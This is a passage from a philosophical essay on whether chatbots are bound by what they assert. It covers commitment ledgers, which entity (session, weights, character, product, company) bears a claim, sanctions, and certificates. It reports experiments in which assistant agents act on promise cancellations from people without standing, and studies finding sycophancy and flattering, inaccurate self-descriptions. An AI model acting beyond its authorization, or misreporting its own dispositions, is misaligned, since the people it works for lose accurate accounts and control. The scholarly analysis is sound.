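| Qwen3.5-9B | 6% | 67% | 46% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4% | 84% | 14% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 85% | 68% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 42% | 0% | 49% | 43% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 77% | 1% | 63% | 39% | 73% |

The ledger nearly eliminated overrides in four of the five models. In Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the override rate fell from 67% to 6%. The exception was Llama, which recorded 97% of the genuine releases but often carried out the promise anyway.

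Without the policy, the ledger made unauthorized release worse. The agents recorded cancellations from almost anyone and then acted on those records. Gemma's rate of unauthorized release, excluding promises it would have dropped anyway, rose from 11% to 55%. In those episodes the scorekeeper had the score wrong, because the ledger listed a promise as cancelled when Alice hadn't released the assistant from it.

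Agents with both the ledger and the policy did best. All five were more accurate than with the policy alone, though only GPT-6 Luna's gain, from 49% to 83%, clearly exceeded the statistical uncertainty. The ledger recorded what had happened to the promise, and the policy specified which messages counted.

An incomplete ledger can also do harm. In another version of the test, the researchers supplied a note listing each open promise and who it was owed to, but didn't update it when she canceled. Gemma's override rate rose from 53% to 74%, presumably because the note still listed the promise as open. Adding a status line that recorded genuine releases lowered the rate to 32%.

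An auditor who kept a ledger of the model's avowals would need a similar rule for what counts as withdrawing one, so that she wouldn't cross off p just because the model later told Ben something incompatible with it.

The experiment doesn't test a ledger like hers. The agent works in one continuing channel, writes most of the entries itself and sees them after every message, so the ledger serves as the agent's own notebook. The note the researchers supplied comes closer to outside scorekeeping, but they wrote it with full knowledge of who had standing, and nobody in the channel used it to challenge the agent. A test of outside scorekeeping would need someone other than the model to keep the ledger across separate sessions, show the model an entry it could not otherwise know about, and ask it to defend or withdraw the claim.

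## Which thing is bound

Every entry in a commitment ledger names who or what is bound by the commitment. For Alice's meeting room, "the assistant" was precise enough, because one program stayed in her team's chat from the request until Friday. The auditor's entry for p, the claim that doctors should never deceive a patient about a diagnosis, names "the model", which could mean several things. If it means Monday's session, then Ben was talking to a different speaker on Tuesday. When that speaker told him r, that deceiving a frightened patient is sometimes right, it contradicted Monday's session but not itself.

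### Five candidates

What is bound by a commitment could be the session, the weights, the character the developer trained, the product people use, or the company behind it. Whether a statement made on Tuesday is still binding later depends on which of these made the commitment.

| Candidate | Is Tuesday's speaker the same as Monday's? | After an update or retirement | When it plays a role |
|---|---|---|---|
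| Session | Only if Ada reopens her chat | Survives if another model can continue the transcript | The role belongs to that session |
| Weights | Yes, if the file is the same | A new file is a new speaker | The same file produces every role |
| Trained character | Yes, if its outlook and manner are much the same | Survives if the new model is similar enough | Not bound by another character's lines |
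| Product | Yes, if it is the same service | Survives an update but not the end of the service | Depends on how the product presents the role |
| Company | Yes | Survives both | Depends on who set up the role |

David Chalmers favors something close to the session. According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he considers as candidates the model itself, the hardware running it, "virtual instances" of it, and threads. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which remains a single cart even if many machines run it. On this view, Ada can return to Monday's chat and challenge the same speaker about p, but the auditor has no contradiction to object to. Deleting the transcript would also matter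 more than it seemed to earlier, because it would remove the speaker bound by the commitment.

The weights stayed the same overnight, but they are a poor candidate for the thing bound by the commitment. The same weights that produced the avowal of p to Ada also produce speeches for stern chaplains and lines for murderers in detective stories. Someone would have to say which of these outputs count as the model's own assertions, and the usual way to do that is to appeal to a character. The weights are also too easy to replace. If they were what was bound, the commitment to Ada would end when the developer fixed a small fault on Wednesday, because the fix would produce a new file.

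The trained character avoids both problems. It is the helpful assistant that answers when nobody has asked for another role, and a new file could preserve it. But nobody has said how similar the new character must be to count as the same one. Its opinions can't be the whole test. If believing p were part of what made it this character, whatever told Ben r would by definition be a different character, and the character could never contradict itself about p.

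A product is easier to identify because its name is on the screen, but its behavior can change while the name stays the same. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports that the rate at which a model gave to partners it knew nothing about rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, with no change in the model's name. Between generations, a behavior can even reverse. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, found that ending a question with "right?" shifted models' agreement by up to 32 percentage points, making older generations more likely to agree and newer ones less likely.

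Such changes don't cancel a product's commitments, but they do make it risky to predict from p what the product will say next month.

*The Artificial Self*, a paper on the identity of AI systems, argues that several of these boundaries are coherent. If so, the auditor can't find a single correct speaker by studying the technology more closely. She has to say which boundary she is using and keep to it. She can't treat all the sessions as one speaker when looking for contradictions and then as separate speakers when the model withdraws a claim in one of them.

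### The argument that nobody is there

A more radical view is that no speaker lasts even through Monday's conversation. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that language models lack a persistent subject, someone who has mental states over time. Her topic is introspection, but the argument also raises a problem for commitment, because if no one persists from one message to the next, no one persists from Ada's session to Ben's.

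She draws on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who calls the chatbot's apparent persistence an illusion. Each reply is a separate processing event, and ten replies might come from ten data centers. Only the text of the conversation connects them. Birch also points out that many models send their input through different sub-networks. This adds little to his case, because these models usually choose sub-networks afresh for each token, as part of how one file computes an answer.

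Zakharova compares the chatbot's "I" to a fictional character's diary. The diary may be full of self-examination, but the character doesn't exist and so can't examine anything. She also argues that a person who feels a headache can't be right that somebody has a headache and wrong about whose it is. A model that describes itself from text can make this mistake, because the text could equally be about another system. So when the auditor pastes in Monday's words and the model answers, "Yes, I said that," its answer doesn't help establish that it did.

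In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply to Birch that when a doctor hands over to a colleague, the clinical notes don't make the second doctor a continuation of the first, but having all the same memories and dispositions presumably would. Two running copies of a model are duplicates in this second sense. Keeling and Street admit that their argument doesn't cover services that pass some messages to a smaller or larger model.

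They mainly reply that Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. They think it arises between the user and the model, as each anticipates the other, and that the conversation records the character's mental states. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they count a pattern as real if describing it allows more efficient predictions than describing everything underneath. Their example is a "glider", a shape that moves across the grid in John Conway's Game of Life, although each square of the grid only switches on or off. Similarly, we can predict what Ada's chatbot will say next about Mrs. Lind more efficiently by assuming that it believes p than by working through billions of weights.

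If they are right, Ada was talking to someone on Monday. But they defend the character's continuity only within a conversation. Ben's conversation produced its own character, and the argument from duplicates doesn't show that the two characters are the same, because the sessions contained different text and so gave them different memories.

So neither side of this dispute identifies a mind that lasted from Monday to Tuesday. But something need not be a mind to be bound by a commitment. Governments are bound by treaties whose signers died long ago, and nobody expects today's ministers to remember signing them. Instead, a government has officials who can answer for it and rules about who succeeds whom. A chatbot has such arrangements only because a company runs it.

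### May the auditor simply decide?

Brandom suggests that scorekeeping also settles when two commitments belong to the same speaker (p. 187). *Responsibility and the Unity of Self* (Graves 2020) quotes his later explanation (p. 559) that a speaker is responsible for what follows from her own claims, but not for what follows from someone else's. If Ada says that Milan is east of Turin, and Ben says that Turin is east of Grenoble, neither is thereby committed to Milan's being east of Grenoble, but one person who said both things would be. In practice, treating someone as a single speaker means drawing conclusions from her statements taken together and objecting when they conflict.

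This looks circular when the auditor applies it to the model. She is entitled to object that p and r conflict only if one speaker asserted both. But if her treating the statements as conflicting is what makes them one speaker's, she could accuse any two people of inconsistency, for example by putting Ada's and Ben's opinions on one scorecard.

The norm view of commitments rules this out because it holds that scorekeepers can be wrong. Suppose two witnesses at a trial are both called Anna Berg, and the clerk merges their testimony. He has made a mistake, even if everyone else in the courtroom makes it too. The practice of taking testimony treats one living human being as one witness, and the clerk can't change that by filing two witnesses as one. Practices also set the boundaries of companies and governments, which have no bodies to count. Brandom's suggestion is plausible as a claim about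 where such boundaries come from, but it doesn't let one scorekeeper draw them as she likes.

So the auditor may not bind Tuesday's session simply by treating it as Monday's speaker. She needs a reason she could give before making the entry. One is that the sessions share weights and training, which makes what happened in Ada's session relevant to Ben's. Another is that the company, if it offers the public a single assistant with a name and a settled outlook, invites people to consider that assistant's statements together.

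If the auditor really counts Ada's and Ben's sessions as the same speaker, she must also accept that either session can withdraw p, because a speaker who is bound by p can take it back. If Ben talks his session into withdrawing p, the auditor must cross it off, and Ada can no longer hold the model to it. Most people would object to this, since one persistent user could release the model from what it had told everyone else. A scorekeeper who holds each session to the model's commitments but doesn't let it withdraw them needs to say who can. The obvious answer is the company, which can change what the product says in every later session.

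Graves raises a related difficulty. In Brandom's reading of Kant, a speaker has to weed out her incompatible commitments, and doing so "produces, sustains, and develops" a unified self. A stateless model can't do this across sessions, so perhaps it isn't one self across sessions. But if unity depended on success, anyone who left a contradiction standing would become two speakers, neither of whom had contradicted herself. A speaker's unity must therefore come from her responsibility for resolving the contradiction. That responsibility makes sense for a product whose company can compare its sessions and correct it, but much less for Ben's session alone, unless somebody shows that session what the model told Ada.

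### Do models repeat themselves?

The case for treating the trained character as the thing bound by a commitment would be stronger if the character kept its views from one session to the next and acted on them. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this with 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have since overtaken these. Each model answered a questionnaire about its attitudes and intentions and then did a related task, sometimes in the same conversation and sometimes in a separate one. The tasks measured risk-taking, honesty about its own confidence, implicit bias, and sycophancy, here a tendency to go along with others.

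The researchers varied the system prompt and the randomness of the model's answers, and calculated correlations across those settings. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Statements in the two set-ups | Behavior in the two set-ups | Statement and behavior, one conversation | Statement and behavior, separate conversations |
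|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.81 | +0.45 | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.59 | −0.02 | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Implicit bias | +0.52 | +0.98 | −0.59 | −0.66 |
| Risk-taking | +0.23 | +0.41 | +0.22 | +0.12 |

Kocielnik and colleagues describe the models' statements as highly consistent on all four tasks, which is somewhat too strong for risk-taking. On sycophancy, the models tended to repeat what they said about themselves, but their statements predicted their behavior only when the questionnaire was still in the conversation. On implicit bias, the more firmly a model said it would avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its answers were. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between what they said and what they did across separate conversations.

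Giving the models detailed personas usually made their statements more stable, but it didn't restore the link in any of the other nine. These were temporary personas written into the prompt, not characters a developer had trained. Even so, a character can evidently describe itself consistently without behaving consistently.

A model's statements about itself may not be about that model in particular. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never do so in any academic subject.

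When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of +0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24. But it was +0.28 when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general", and +0.35 when they used other models' answers about *themselves*. The newest models did no better at picking out their own tendencies. The only reliable effect of asking a model about itself was to make the answers more flattering.

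In the evaluations of whether agents follow a policy, most of the measurable variation was specific to the model. So the weights give each model a distinctive pattern of behavior, but its self-descriptions capture little of it.

Blandfort and Pawar gave each model a record of its own past behavior and gave the same record to another language model acting as an outside analyst. The analyst's predictions were better, at +0.28 against +0.19. An outside scorekeeper who reads a model's record therefore needn't assume that the model would interpret it better.

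Both studies are about how models describe and predict their own behavior, whereas p is a view about doctors. They give good reason to doubt a model that says, "I would never give in to pressure." They don't measure how often a model would repeat p, so the auditor would have to do that herself.

### Eighty-eight times out of a hundred

Suppose the auditor opens 100 fresh sessions and asks each one, in the same words, whether doctors may deceive a patient about a diagnosis. In 88 sessions the model asserts p, and in the other 12 it asserts r. She wants to know how often it would assert p in the long run. With f for the observed share (0.88), n for the number of sessions (100) and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives:

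(f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.899 ± 0.067) / 1.038

The interval, about 80% to 93%, covers only the uncertainty from trying 100 sessions rather than many thousands. It doesn't cover other wordings, Ben's sympathetic case, or next month's version of the model.

The frequency describes what the model does, and the 12 answers of r are as much a part of it as the 88 answers of p. A commitment would make some of those answers a fault. The result therefore doesn't show that the model is "88% committed to p", or that it is committed to p because most of its answers were p. A loaded die that lands on six 88 times out of 100 isn't committed to six, and when it lands on two it hasn't gone back on anything. A speaker also needs only one assertion to undertake a commitment.

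The auditor's record should depend on who counts as the speaker. If each session is a separate speaker, 88 speakers are committed to p and 12 to r, and none has contradicted itself. If all the sessions belong to one speaker, that speaker is committed to both claims and entitled to neither, as it would be if the split were 50 to 50. However the auditor divides the sessions into speakers, the majority for p does not itself create a commitment to p.

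The count still helps her. It makes it unlikely that the model told Ada p through a fluke in token sampling. It is also evidence of a settled disposition, which matters if speakers must keep acknowledging their claims to stay bound by them. She can also use it to estimate how often answers will conflict. If the true rate of answering p is 88%, two strangers who ask this question will get incompatible answers about 21% of the time (2 × 0.88 × 0.12). Among ten strangers, the chance that at least one will hear r is about 72%.

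She could learn more by continuing the sessions. In the 12 where the model asserted r, she could show it p with Monday's reasons for it and ask which claim it stands by. If it gave up r nearly every time, she would have a much better case that the trained character holds p and sometimes misstates its view. In the other 88 sessions, she would also need to show the model r and press just as hard, because a model that switches in both directions is only agreeing with the auditor.

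### The company as debtor

The company is the only candidate that clearly lasts from Monday to Tuesday, and a Canadian case shows what follows from treating it as the one bound. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page that said they could not claim the fare after traveling. Moffatt booked a flight and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

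Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and emailed it to the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt's screenshot and the airline's continued existence were enough to hold the airline responsible for the answer, and nobody asked whether the chatbot remembered the conversation or was still the same chatbot.

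Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

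The decision carries limited weight as a precedent. As Business Law Today points out, the tribunal isn't a court. Air Canada also gave no information about what kind of program the chatbot was, so the ruling doesn't depend on anything specific to language models.

More importantly, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation rather than enforcing a promise. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The money left Moffatt roughly where paying the lower fare would have, so the airline paid about what it would have cost to honor the chatbot's statement. But if Moffatt had taken the screenshot and then stayed at home, there would have been no loss and therefore no claim.

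Ada is in that position, since she heard a moral opinion from a chatbot and has lost nothing by it. The company also may not hold the opinion. An airline's chatbot that explains refunds is describing the airline's own policy, but a developer whose model discusses medical ethics may have no view about what Dr. Okafor should tell Mrs. Lind. Whether a company can assert p through its model is a harder question than whether it must pay for careless information. Still, the company can be asked to answer for offering the public one assistant that tells Ada p and Ben r, and of the candidates, only the company can do something about every session at once.

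## Whether a model can be sanctioned and made to answer

Air Canada paid for what its chatbot told Moffatt, but the chatbot faced no penalty. Some philosophers think this matters for whether a chatbot can assert anything. If only a speaker that can be penalized can make assertions, then the model undertook no commitment to p (doctors should never deceive a patient about a diagnosis) when it talked to Ada on Monday, so it had no commitment to forget by Tuesday.

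### Two requirements for making assertions

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the people it deals with can sanction it. An output has a descriptive function if its function is to be true or informative. After only the first phase of training, a model produces likely text, so its sentences lack this function. Developers may give them it by training the model further to answer correctly and stick to its sources. Ada's chatbot could therefore meet this requirement for factual claims. It is less clear that it does so for moral views such as p, because nobody has a list of correct answers to questions in medical ethics.

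The requirement about sanctions comes from treating assertion as a social practice with norms. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) describes Butlin and Viebahn's view that a speaker is open to sanction only if listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how often a chatbot is right and whether it contradicts itself. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to this, because developers adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. But Butlin and Viebahn think losing credibility isn't bad for any chatbot.

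Butlin and Viebahn use an imaginary thermometer to explain why having interests matters. People press a button on it when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People are keeping track of its credibility and the device responds, yet it seems wrong to say that they are sanctioning it or that its readings are assertions, because nothing is good or bad for a thermometer. Butlin and Viebahn don't fully explain what it takes to have interests, but they suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or in its surroundings.

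### Do the systems of 2026 have anything to lose?

Butlin and Viebahn's examples were Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, which both predate ChatGPT. Models have become far more capable since then, but a very capable model could still have no interests.

Recent models seem to have a definite standard for when people may assert things. *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026) infers from models' answers what that standard allows a character called Robin to say in 12 situations, and compares the results with four possible rules. The best match was a rule that Robin may assert only what she believes, even if her evidence points the other way. So the models apply a norm of assertion to other speakers, but this doesn't show whether breaking such a norm is bad for the models themselves.

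A more relevant change is that models now often work as agents. The assistant arranging Alice's meeting has something like an aim, which it will have trouble achieving if her team stops believing its messages. In that thin sense, losing credibility is bad for the assistant. But the aim comes from instructions in its input and lasts only as long as the task. Monday's session had at most the aim of answering Ada, which it did, so when the auditor finds the contradiction, no aim remains from Monday that a loss of credibility could frustrate. The change therefore weakens Butlin and Viebahn's argument for an agent in the middle of a task, but leaves it about as strong as before when the penalty comes the next day.

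Williams and Bayne think the argument asks too much of speakers in general. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when her father asks what she did today is doing something close to asserting, yet losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. They conclude that assertion comes in degrees and call both toddlers and chatbots "proto-asserters", speakers who have only some of the features of an asserter or have them only partly. The comparison is a good objection to making credibility the test. But a toddler cares about plenty of other things, and adults talk to her partly because she, unlike Ada's session, will grow into a full speaker.

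### The boy who cried wolf

Brandom's account allows a different reply, because it doesn't require a sanction to hurt (pp. 164–165, 178–180). The absent recruit's court-martial was an external sanction, but a sanction can also be internal, which means losing some of one's standing in the practice. The boy who cried wolf is the familiar example. After enough false alarms, the villagers stop treating his cry as a reason to come running, and it no longer entitles anyone to conclude that there is a wolf.

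A single claim loses its authority in the same way when its speaker can't defend it. Neither penalty depends on the speaker's memory. If the boy forgot every night that he had ever cried wolf, the villagers would still remember, and they would be right to stay at home. They would only have to be sure that he was the same boy. For a chatbot, that means settling the difficult question of which thing is bound by what was said.

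It is harder to say whether the boy has to mind losing his standing for the loss to count as a sanction. The wolf eating the sheep makes the fable a warning to children, but the boy had lost his standing before the wolf arrived. Butlin and Viebahn could answer with a variation on their thermometer example. People in an office learn to ignore a faulty fire alarm, and nobody thinks they have punished it. If the boy doesn't care what the villagers think, their staying at home may likewise be just a sensible precaution.

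The alarm recovers when a technician repairs it, and nobody asks it for reasons. But if Ada takes the star off p, the model could get the star back by giving a good argument. Ada's response is therefore more than a lower estimate of the model's reliability, and it makes sense whether or not the model cares about the star.

Riesenfeld (2014), in *Brandom and the boy who cried wolf*, objects more generally that a rule people ought to follow is one they can break, so no rule can be both normative and necessary, as Brandom's rules of inference are supposed to be. If a claim automatically lost its authority when its author failed to defend it, the loss would hardly be a penalty. But listeners can break the rule against relying on undefended claims, and they do so whenever they keep repeating one. The rule is therefore at least a norm for listeners. Under it, Ada should not cite the model for p,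 whatever is going on inside the model.

This kind of sanction protects listeners, but it can't deter a speaker who has nothing to lose. A columnist who knows that readers will stop believing her if she gets things wrong has a reason to check her facts, but nothing suggests that the model had any such reason on Monday. Anything that would make a model more careful has to work through the people who build and run it.

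### Retraining, withdrawal and distrust

The penalty people mention most often is retraining. Ada can press the thumbs-down button below a reply, and the developer may use such ratings to train the next version. The developer pays for the retraining, and it comes too late to affect Monday's session, which is already over. If the commitment binds the weights, retraining replaces the speaker rather than penalizing it. If it binds the trained character, retraining is more like correction, as when an adult tells a child that the animal in a picture is a rhinoceros, not a dinosaur. Butlin and Viebahn require that a speaker can be sanctioned by the agents it interacts with, but Ada can only submit a rating, not impose retraining.

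A company can also withdraw a model from use. The company then loses any income the model brought in, and people who built their work around the model have to find another, although they did nothing wrong. The file of weights can sit unused on a disk. Companies also retire models because newer ones are better or cheaper to run, and retirement for that reason would be no different for the model.

A loss of users' trust comes closest to what happened to the boy, because people stop treating the model's word as a reason to believe things. This hurts the product's reputation and, through lost sales, the company. But news spreads through a village, while Ben has no idea what the model told Ada, so the product will lose standing with him only if somebody like the auditor publishes what she found. Distrust is also hard to limit to the model at fault. A corrected version with the same name may inherit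 it, and some people will distrust every chatbot.

### What an asserter owes

Philosophers often fail to distinguish two kinds of commitment to a claim, which Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, calls accountability and discursive responsibility. A speaker is accountable for a claim if others may sanction her when it turns out to be false, for example by criticizing her or trusting her less. She is discursively responsible for it if she has to defend it or take it back when someone legitimately challenges it.

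Marsili shows that a speaker can be open to criticism for a false claim without having a duty to defend it, and vice versa. At a dinner with colleagues, a man says he bets that two absent coworkers, Maria and Luigi, are in bed together. If someone asks how he knows, he can reply that he was only guessing, so he has no duty to defend the claim. But if he never invited Maria and had begged Luigi to stay late at the office, his colleagues are entitled to criticize him for what he suggested. Someone who agrees to argue, in the manner of Jonathan Swift, that it is commendable to eat children has to defend the claim, but nobody is entitled to blame him for its being false.

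According to Marsili, the threat of sanctions gives a speaker an incentive to answer challenges, not an obligation to. That limits what Butlin and Viebahn's argument can show about Ada's chatbot. Even if the model has nothing to lose, and so no incentive to defend p, it could still have a duty to defend p or withdraw it.

Butlin and Viebahn could reply that assertion, as Marsili defines it, also involves accountability. Without accountability, the model would be like the man arguing for eating children, except that nobody told Ada she was listening to an exercise. One possible answer is that Marsili defines accountability as other people's permission to impose sanctions, whether or not the sanctions have any effect. A bankrupt man can be liable for a fine he will never pay. This answer saves the definition, but accountability without effective sanctions isn't much use to Ada.

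Fortunately, she doesn't need it for p. If somebody says that Prospero brought the Prosecco (Marsili's example), a look at the table may prove him wrong, and then the question of blame comes up. No check that simple will show that p is false. People can reasonably expect someone with a view about medical ethics to argue for it or give it up.

### Answering on Tuesday for Monday's claim

Suppose the auditor opens a new session on Tuesday, pastes in Monday's transcript, and asks the model to defend p or withdraw it. The model can do either. If it defends p, it can repeat any reasons in the transcript or offer new ones. New reasons are just as good, because the scorekeeping rules don't depend on how a speaker arrived at her claim. A scholar rereading an article she wrote thirty years ago may be in much the same position, since she can defend or retract it without recalling what first convinced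 her.

The new session still cannot answer some questions. Marsili distinguishes "Is that true?", which is about the claim, from "What makes you think that?", which is about the speaker's grounds. He takes assertions to be distinctive in calling for an answer to the first kind of question. The new session can answer "Is it true that doctors should never deceive a patient?" without knowing anything about Monday, and it can say what makes it think so now. But if the auditor asks what made it think so on Monday, it can rely only on the transcript.

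The model also cannot settle what Monday's session meant. If the auditor asks whether p was supposed to cover patients too ill to understand the doctor, the model can suggest a reading, but its reading has no more authority than Ada's. A person can often say, "I meant competent adults," and be taken at her word. The model's lack of memory is a real disadvantage here, though it would be a smaller one if Monday's session had spelled out what it meant.

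A more serious worry is that the model may withdraw p just because someone has questioned it. The auditor can test for this by raising strong and weak objections in separate new sessions. In some, she could describe a patient who asked in advance to hear only good news, which is a strong objection to "never". In others, she could say just as confidently that deceiving patients saves time, which is a weak one. If the model withdraws p about equally often in both cases, it is probably reacting to her disagreement and not to her reasons. If it withdraws p mainly after the strong objection, she can treat its answers as real defenses and withdrawals, whether or not it cares about having been right.

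### Certificates in place of remembered reasons

Speakers who will forget their reasons could attach those reasons to a claim when they make it. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes something like this for machines in high-stakes domains, where their statements can affect people's health, liberty or legal status, or public debate. In these domains, a system may flatly assert or deny a claim only if it presents a certificate of entitlement, which sets out its grounds in a form that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined".

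In Jülich's main example, a citizen asks a fictional chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption when he leased out oil reserves. The standard that the chatbot has to apply requires, among other things, that he received a benefit worth at least $500,000. Let ℓ and u be the lowest and highest values that the evidence allows, and τ the threshold. For this part of the claim, the rule is:

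- If ℓ ≥ τ, the benefit meets the threshold.
- If u < τ, it does not.
- Otherwise, the matter is undetermined.

The early records put the benefit between $300,000 and $800,000, so they don't establish whether it met the $500,000 threshold. They also don't show that the secretary received the money, that the leases were below market value, or that he granted them in exchange for it. The chatbot has to say that it isn't entitled to a verdict either way. Later, a congressional committee finds that payments did buy the favorable terms, and its records narrow the range to between $760,000 and $840,000. The other elements are now supported too, so the chatbot may assert that the secretary's conduct meets the standard. A citizen can accept all this and still ask who set the threshold and why.

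Denials are harder to certify. Ruling out one suspicious payment doesn't show that there were no others. Jülich also proves that a system which gave a certified yes or no in every case it covers would amount to a procedure for deciding all of them. Where no such procedure exists, the system must sometimes abstain or give verdicts without certificates.

For factual claims, a certificate is better than a memory in some ways. It fixes the grounds at the time of the claim, so a later session can't replace them with more impressive ones, and an auditor can check it without querying the model. The system can also lose its entitlement when new findings come in, even if the model hasn't changed.

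The proposal works much less well for p, because there is no agreed standard for auditors to check a moral view against. Jülich says that if a claim can't be broken down into parts that the public can contest, the system must answer "Undetermined" rather than make up a breakdown. So if a conversation about medical ethics counts as high-stakes, the model shouldn't have given Ada p as a verdict. Adding "I believe" wouldn't have been enough, because Jülich also requires a certificate for a hedged statement that still works as a verdict. The model could have told her, with a certificate, what a particular code of medical ethics requires. A looser version would suit p better. The software would store the model's reasons with the avowal and show both to any later session that has to answer for it. The stored reasons would replace the memory of them, but they wouldn't certify that p is correct.

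Certificates also help only if somebody reads them. Jülich cites an experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. And a certificate can pass the check even when its source is unreliable. The committee's finding, for example, could pass even if the secretary's friends controlled the committee. Jülich accepts that a certificate supplies grounds that people can contest, and that someone else has to take responsibility.

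### Is there a gap in responsibility?

One suggestion is that whoever the machine speaks for is responsible for what it says. In an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the store for flour, and he is responsible for what she says on his behalf. Philosophers call this assertion by proxy.

Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit. A spokesperson who chooses her own words makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can sanction her if she gets it wrong. To be a proxy of the second kind, a chatbot would need capacities that Butlin and Viebahn say chatbots lack. The hospital's chatbot is reading a script when it repeats "We never deceive patients" from its system prompt. But nobody scripted p, and perhaps nobody at the company believes it. Williams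 and Bayne also object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no clear principal on whose behalf it speaks. A company could make itself the principal by publishing its assistant's views and undertaking to defend them, but it would have to do so deliberately.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that this leaves some statements with nobody to answer for them. Assertions and promises create duties to particular people. Suppose an imaginary assistant called Alexa 2.0 agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't. The user comes home to cold food and seems to deserve an apology or an explanation. Löhr thinks Amazon doesn't owe her one, because the assistant is still learning from her and the company can neither predict nor control what it does. Amazon would be responsible if the assistant were defective or made racist remarks, but this one is working as advertised.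 The assistant itself doesn't seem to be the kind of thing that can owe anyone anything.

Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or accept that chatbots don't really speak, which leaves us with no language for what they are doing. He prefers to broaden the notion.

The second option isn't as bad as he suggests. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversations with chatbots as a kind of make-believe, in which people pretend that the chatbot is a speaker and use the ordinary words for speech. Williams and Bayne complain that this makes a chatbot just a more convincing prop than a calculator. They may be right, but people would still have a way to describe what the chatbot does.

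Some philosophers also support broadening our concepts. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible*, predict that philosophers will find current theories of assertion too centered on human beings and will develop a more abstract notion that fits machines. They may be right, but even if Alexa 2.0 can make assertions in this broader sense, the user still won't know who should explain the cold food.

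Löhr's argument that the company isn't responsible also assumes that the network changes after the customer buys it. But the big consumer chatbots of 2026 adapt to a user only through stored text, not through changes to the network. The company can test the model as often as it likes and controls much of the model's input. It can't predict every sentence the model will produce, but it can still answer for them, just as a newspaper prints corrections even though it can't predict which articles will contain mistakes.

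The best reply to Löhr is that the gap appears only if one party has to take on everything that a human asserter takes on. Marsili's distinction allows different parties to take on different parts. A session with p in its context can defend or withdraw the claim in a conversation with Ada, so she gets an answer addressed to her. The company can bear the penalties and correct the product. But nobody is left to feel sorry. Löhr's assistant says "I apologize!" after getting a movie time wrong, but if nothing matters to it, the apology expresses no regret. The lack of regret would be a real loss to someone who had relied on a chatbot's promise during an illness, but Ada mainly needs to know whether p is right and whether she may go on citing the model for it.

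Dividing the work like this makes it easier for each side to leave things to the other. A session can take back p when talking to Ada without changing anything for the next person who asks, and the company can say it never held the view. So somebody at the company has to be responsible for collecting the challenges the model couldn't meet and deciding what later sessions should say.

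## Whether a speaker must keep score itself

So far, people have done all the scorekeeping. Ada has an index card, the auditor has two transcripts, and somebody at the company may have to collect the challenges that the model couldn't meet. But in Brandom's game, every participant keeps score on all the others and is scored by them. Brandom also holds (p. 171) that what interpreters attribute to a creature that interprets nobody is only derivative, meaning that its standing depends on the interpreters. Saying that a thermostat thinks the room is cold helps people predict when the heating will come on, even though the thermostat has no opinion about the room. If the model is like the thermostat in this respect, Ada may write p (doctors should never deceive a patient about a diagnosis) on her card, but the card describes how she treats the model, not a commitment that the model has.

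This objection is that the model didn't undertake a commitment when it talked to Ada on Monday. The argument that a commitment can outlast memory depends on the model having undertaken one. If the objection is right, a perfect memory wouldn't help the model, because it would have no commitment to remember.

### Why the players have to keep score

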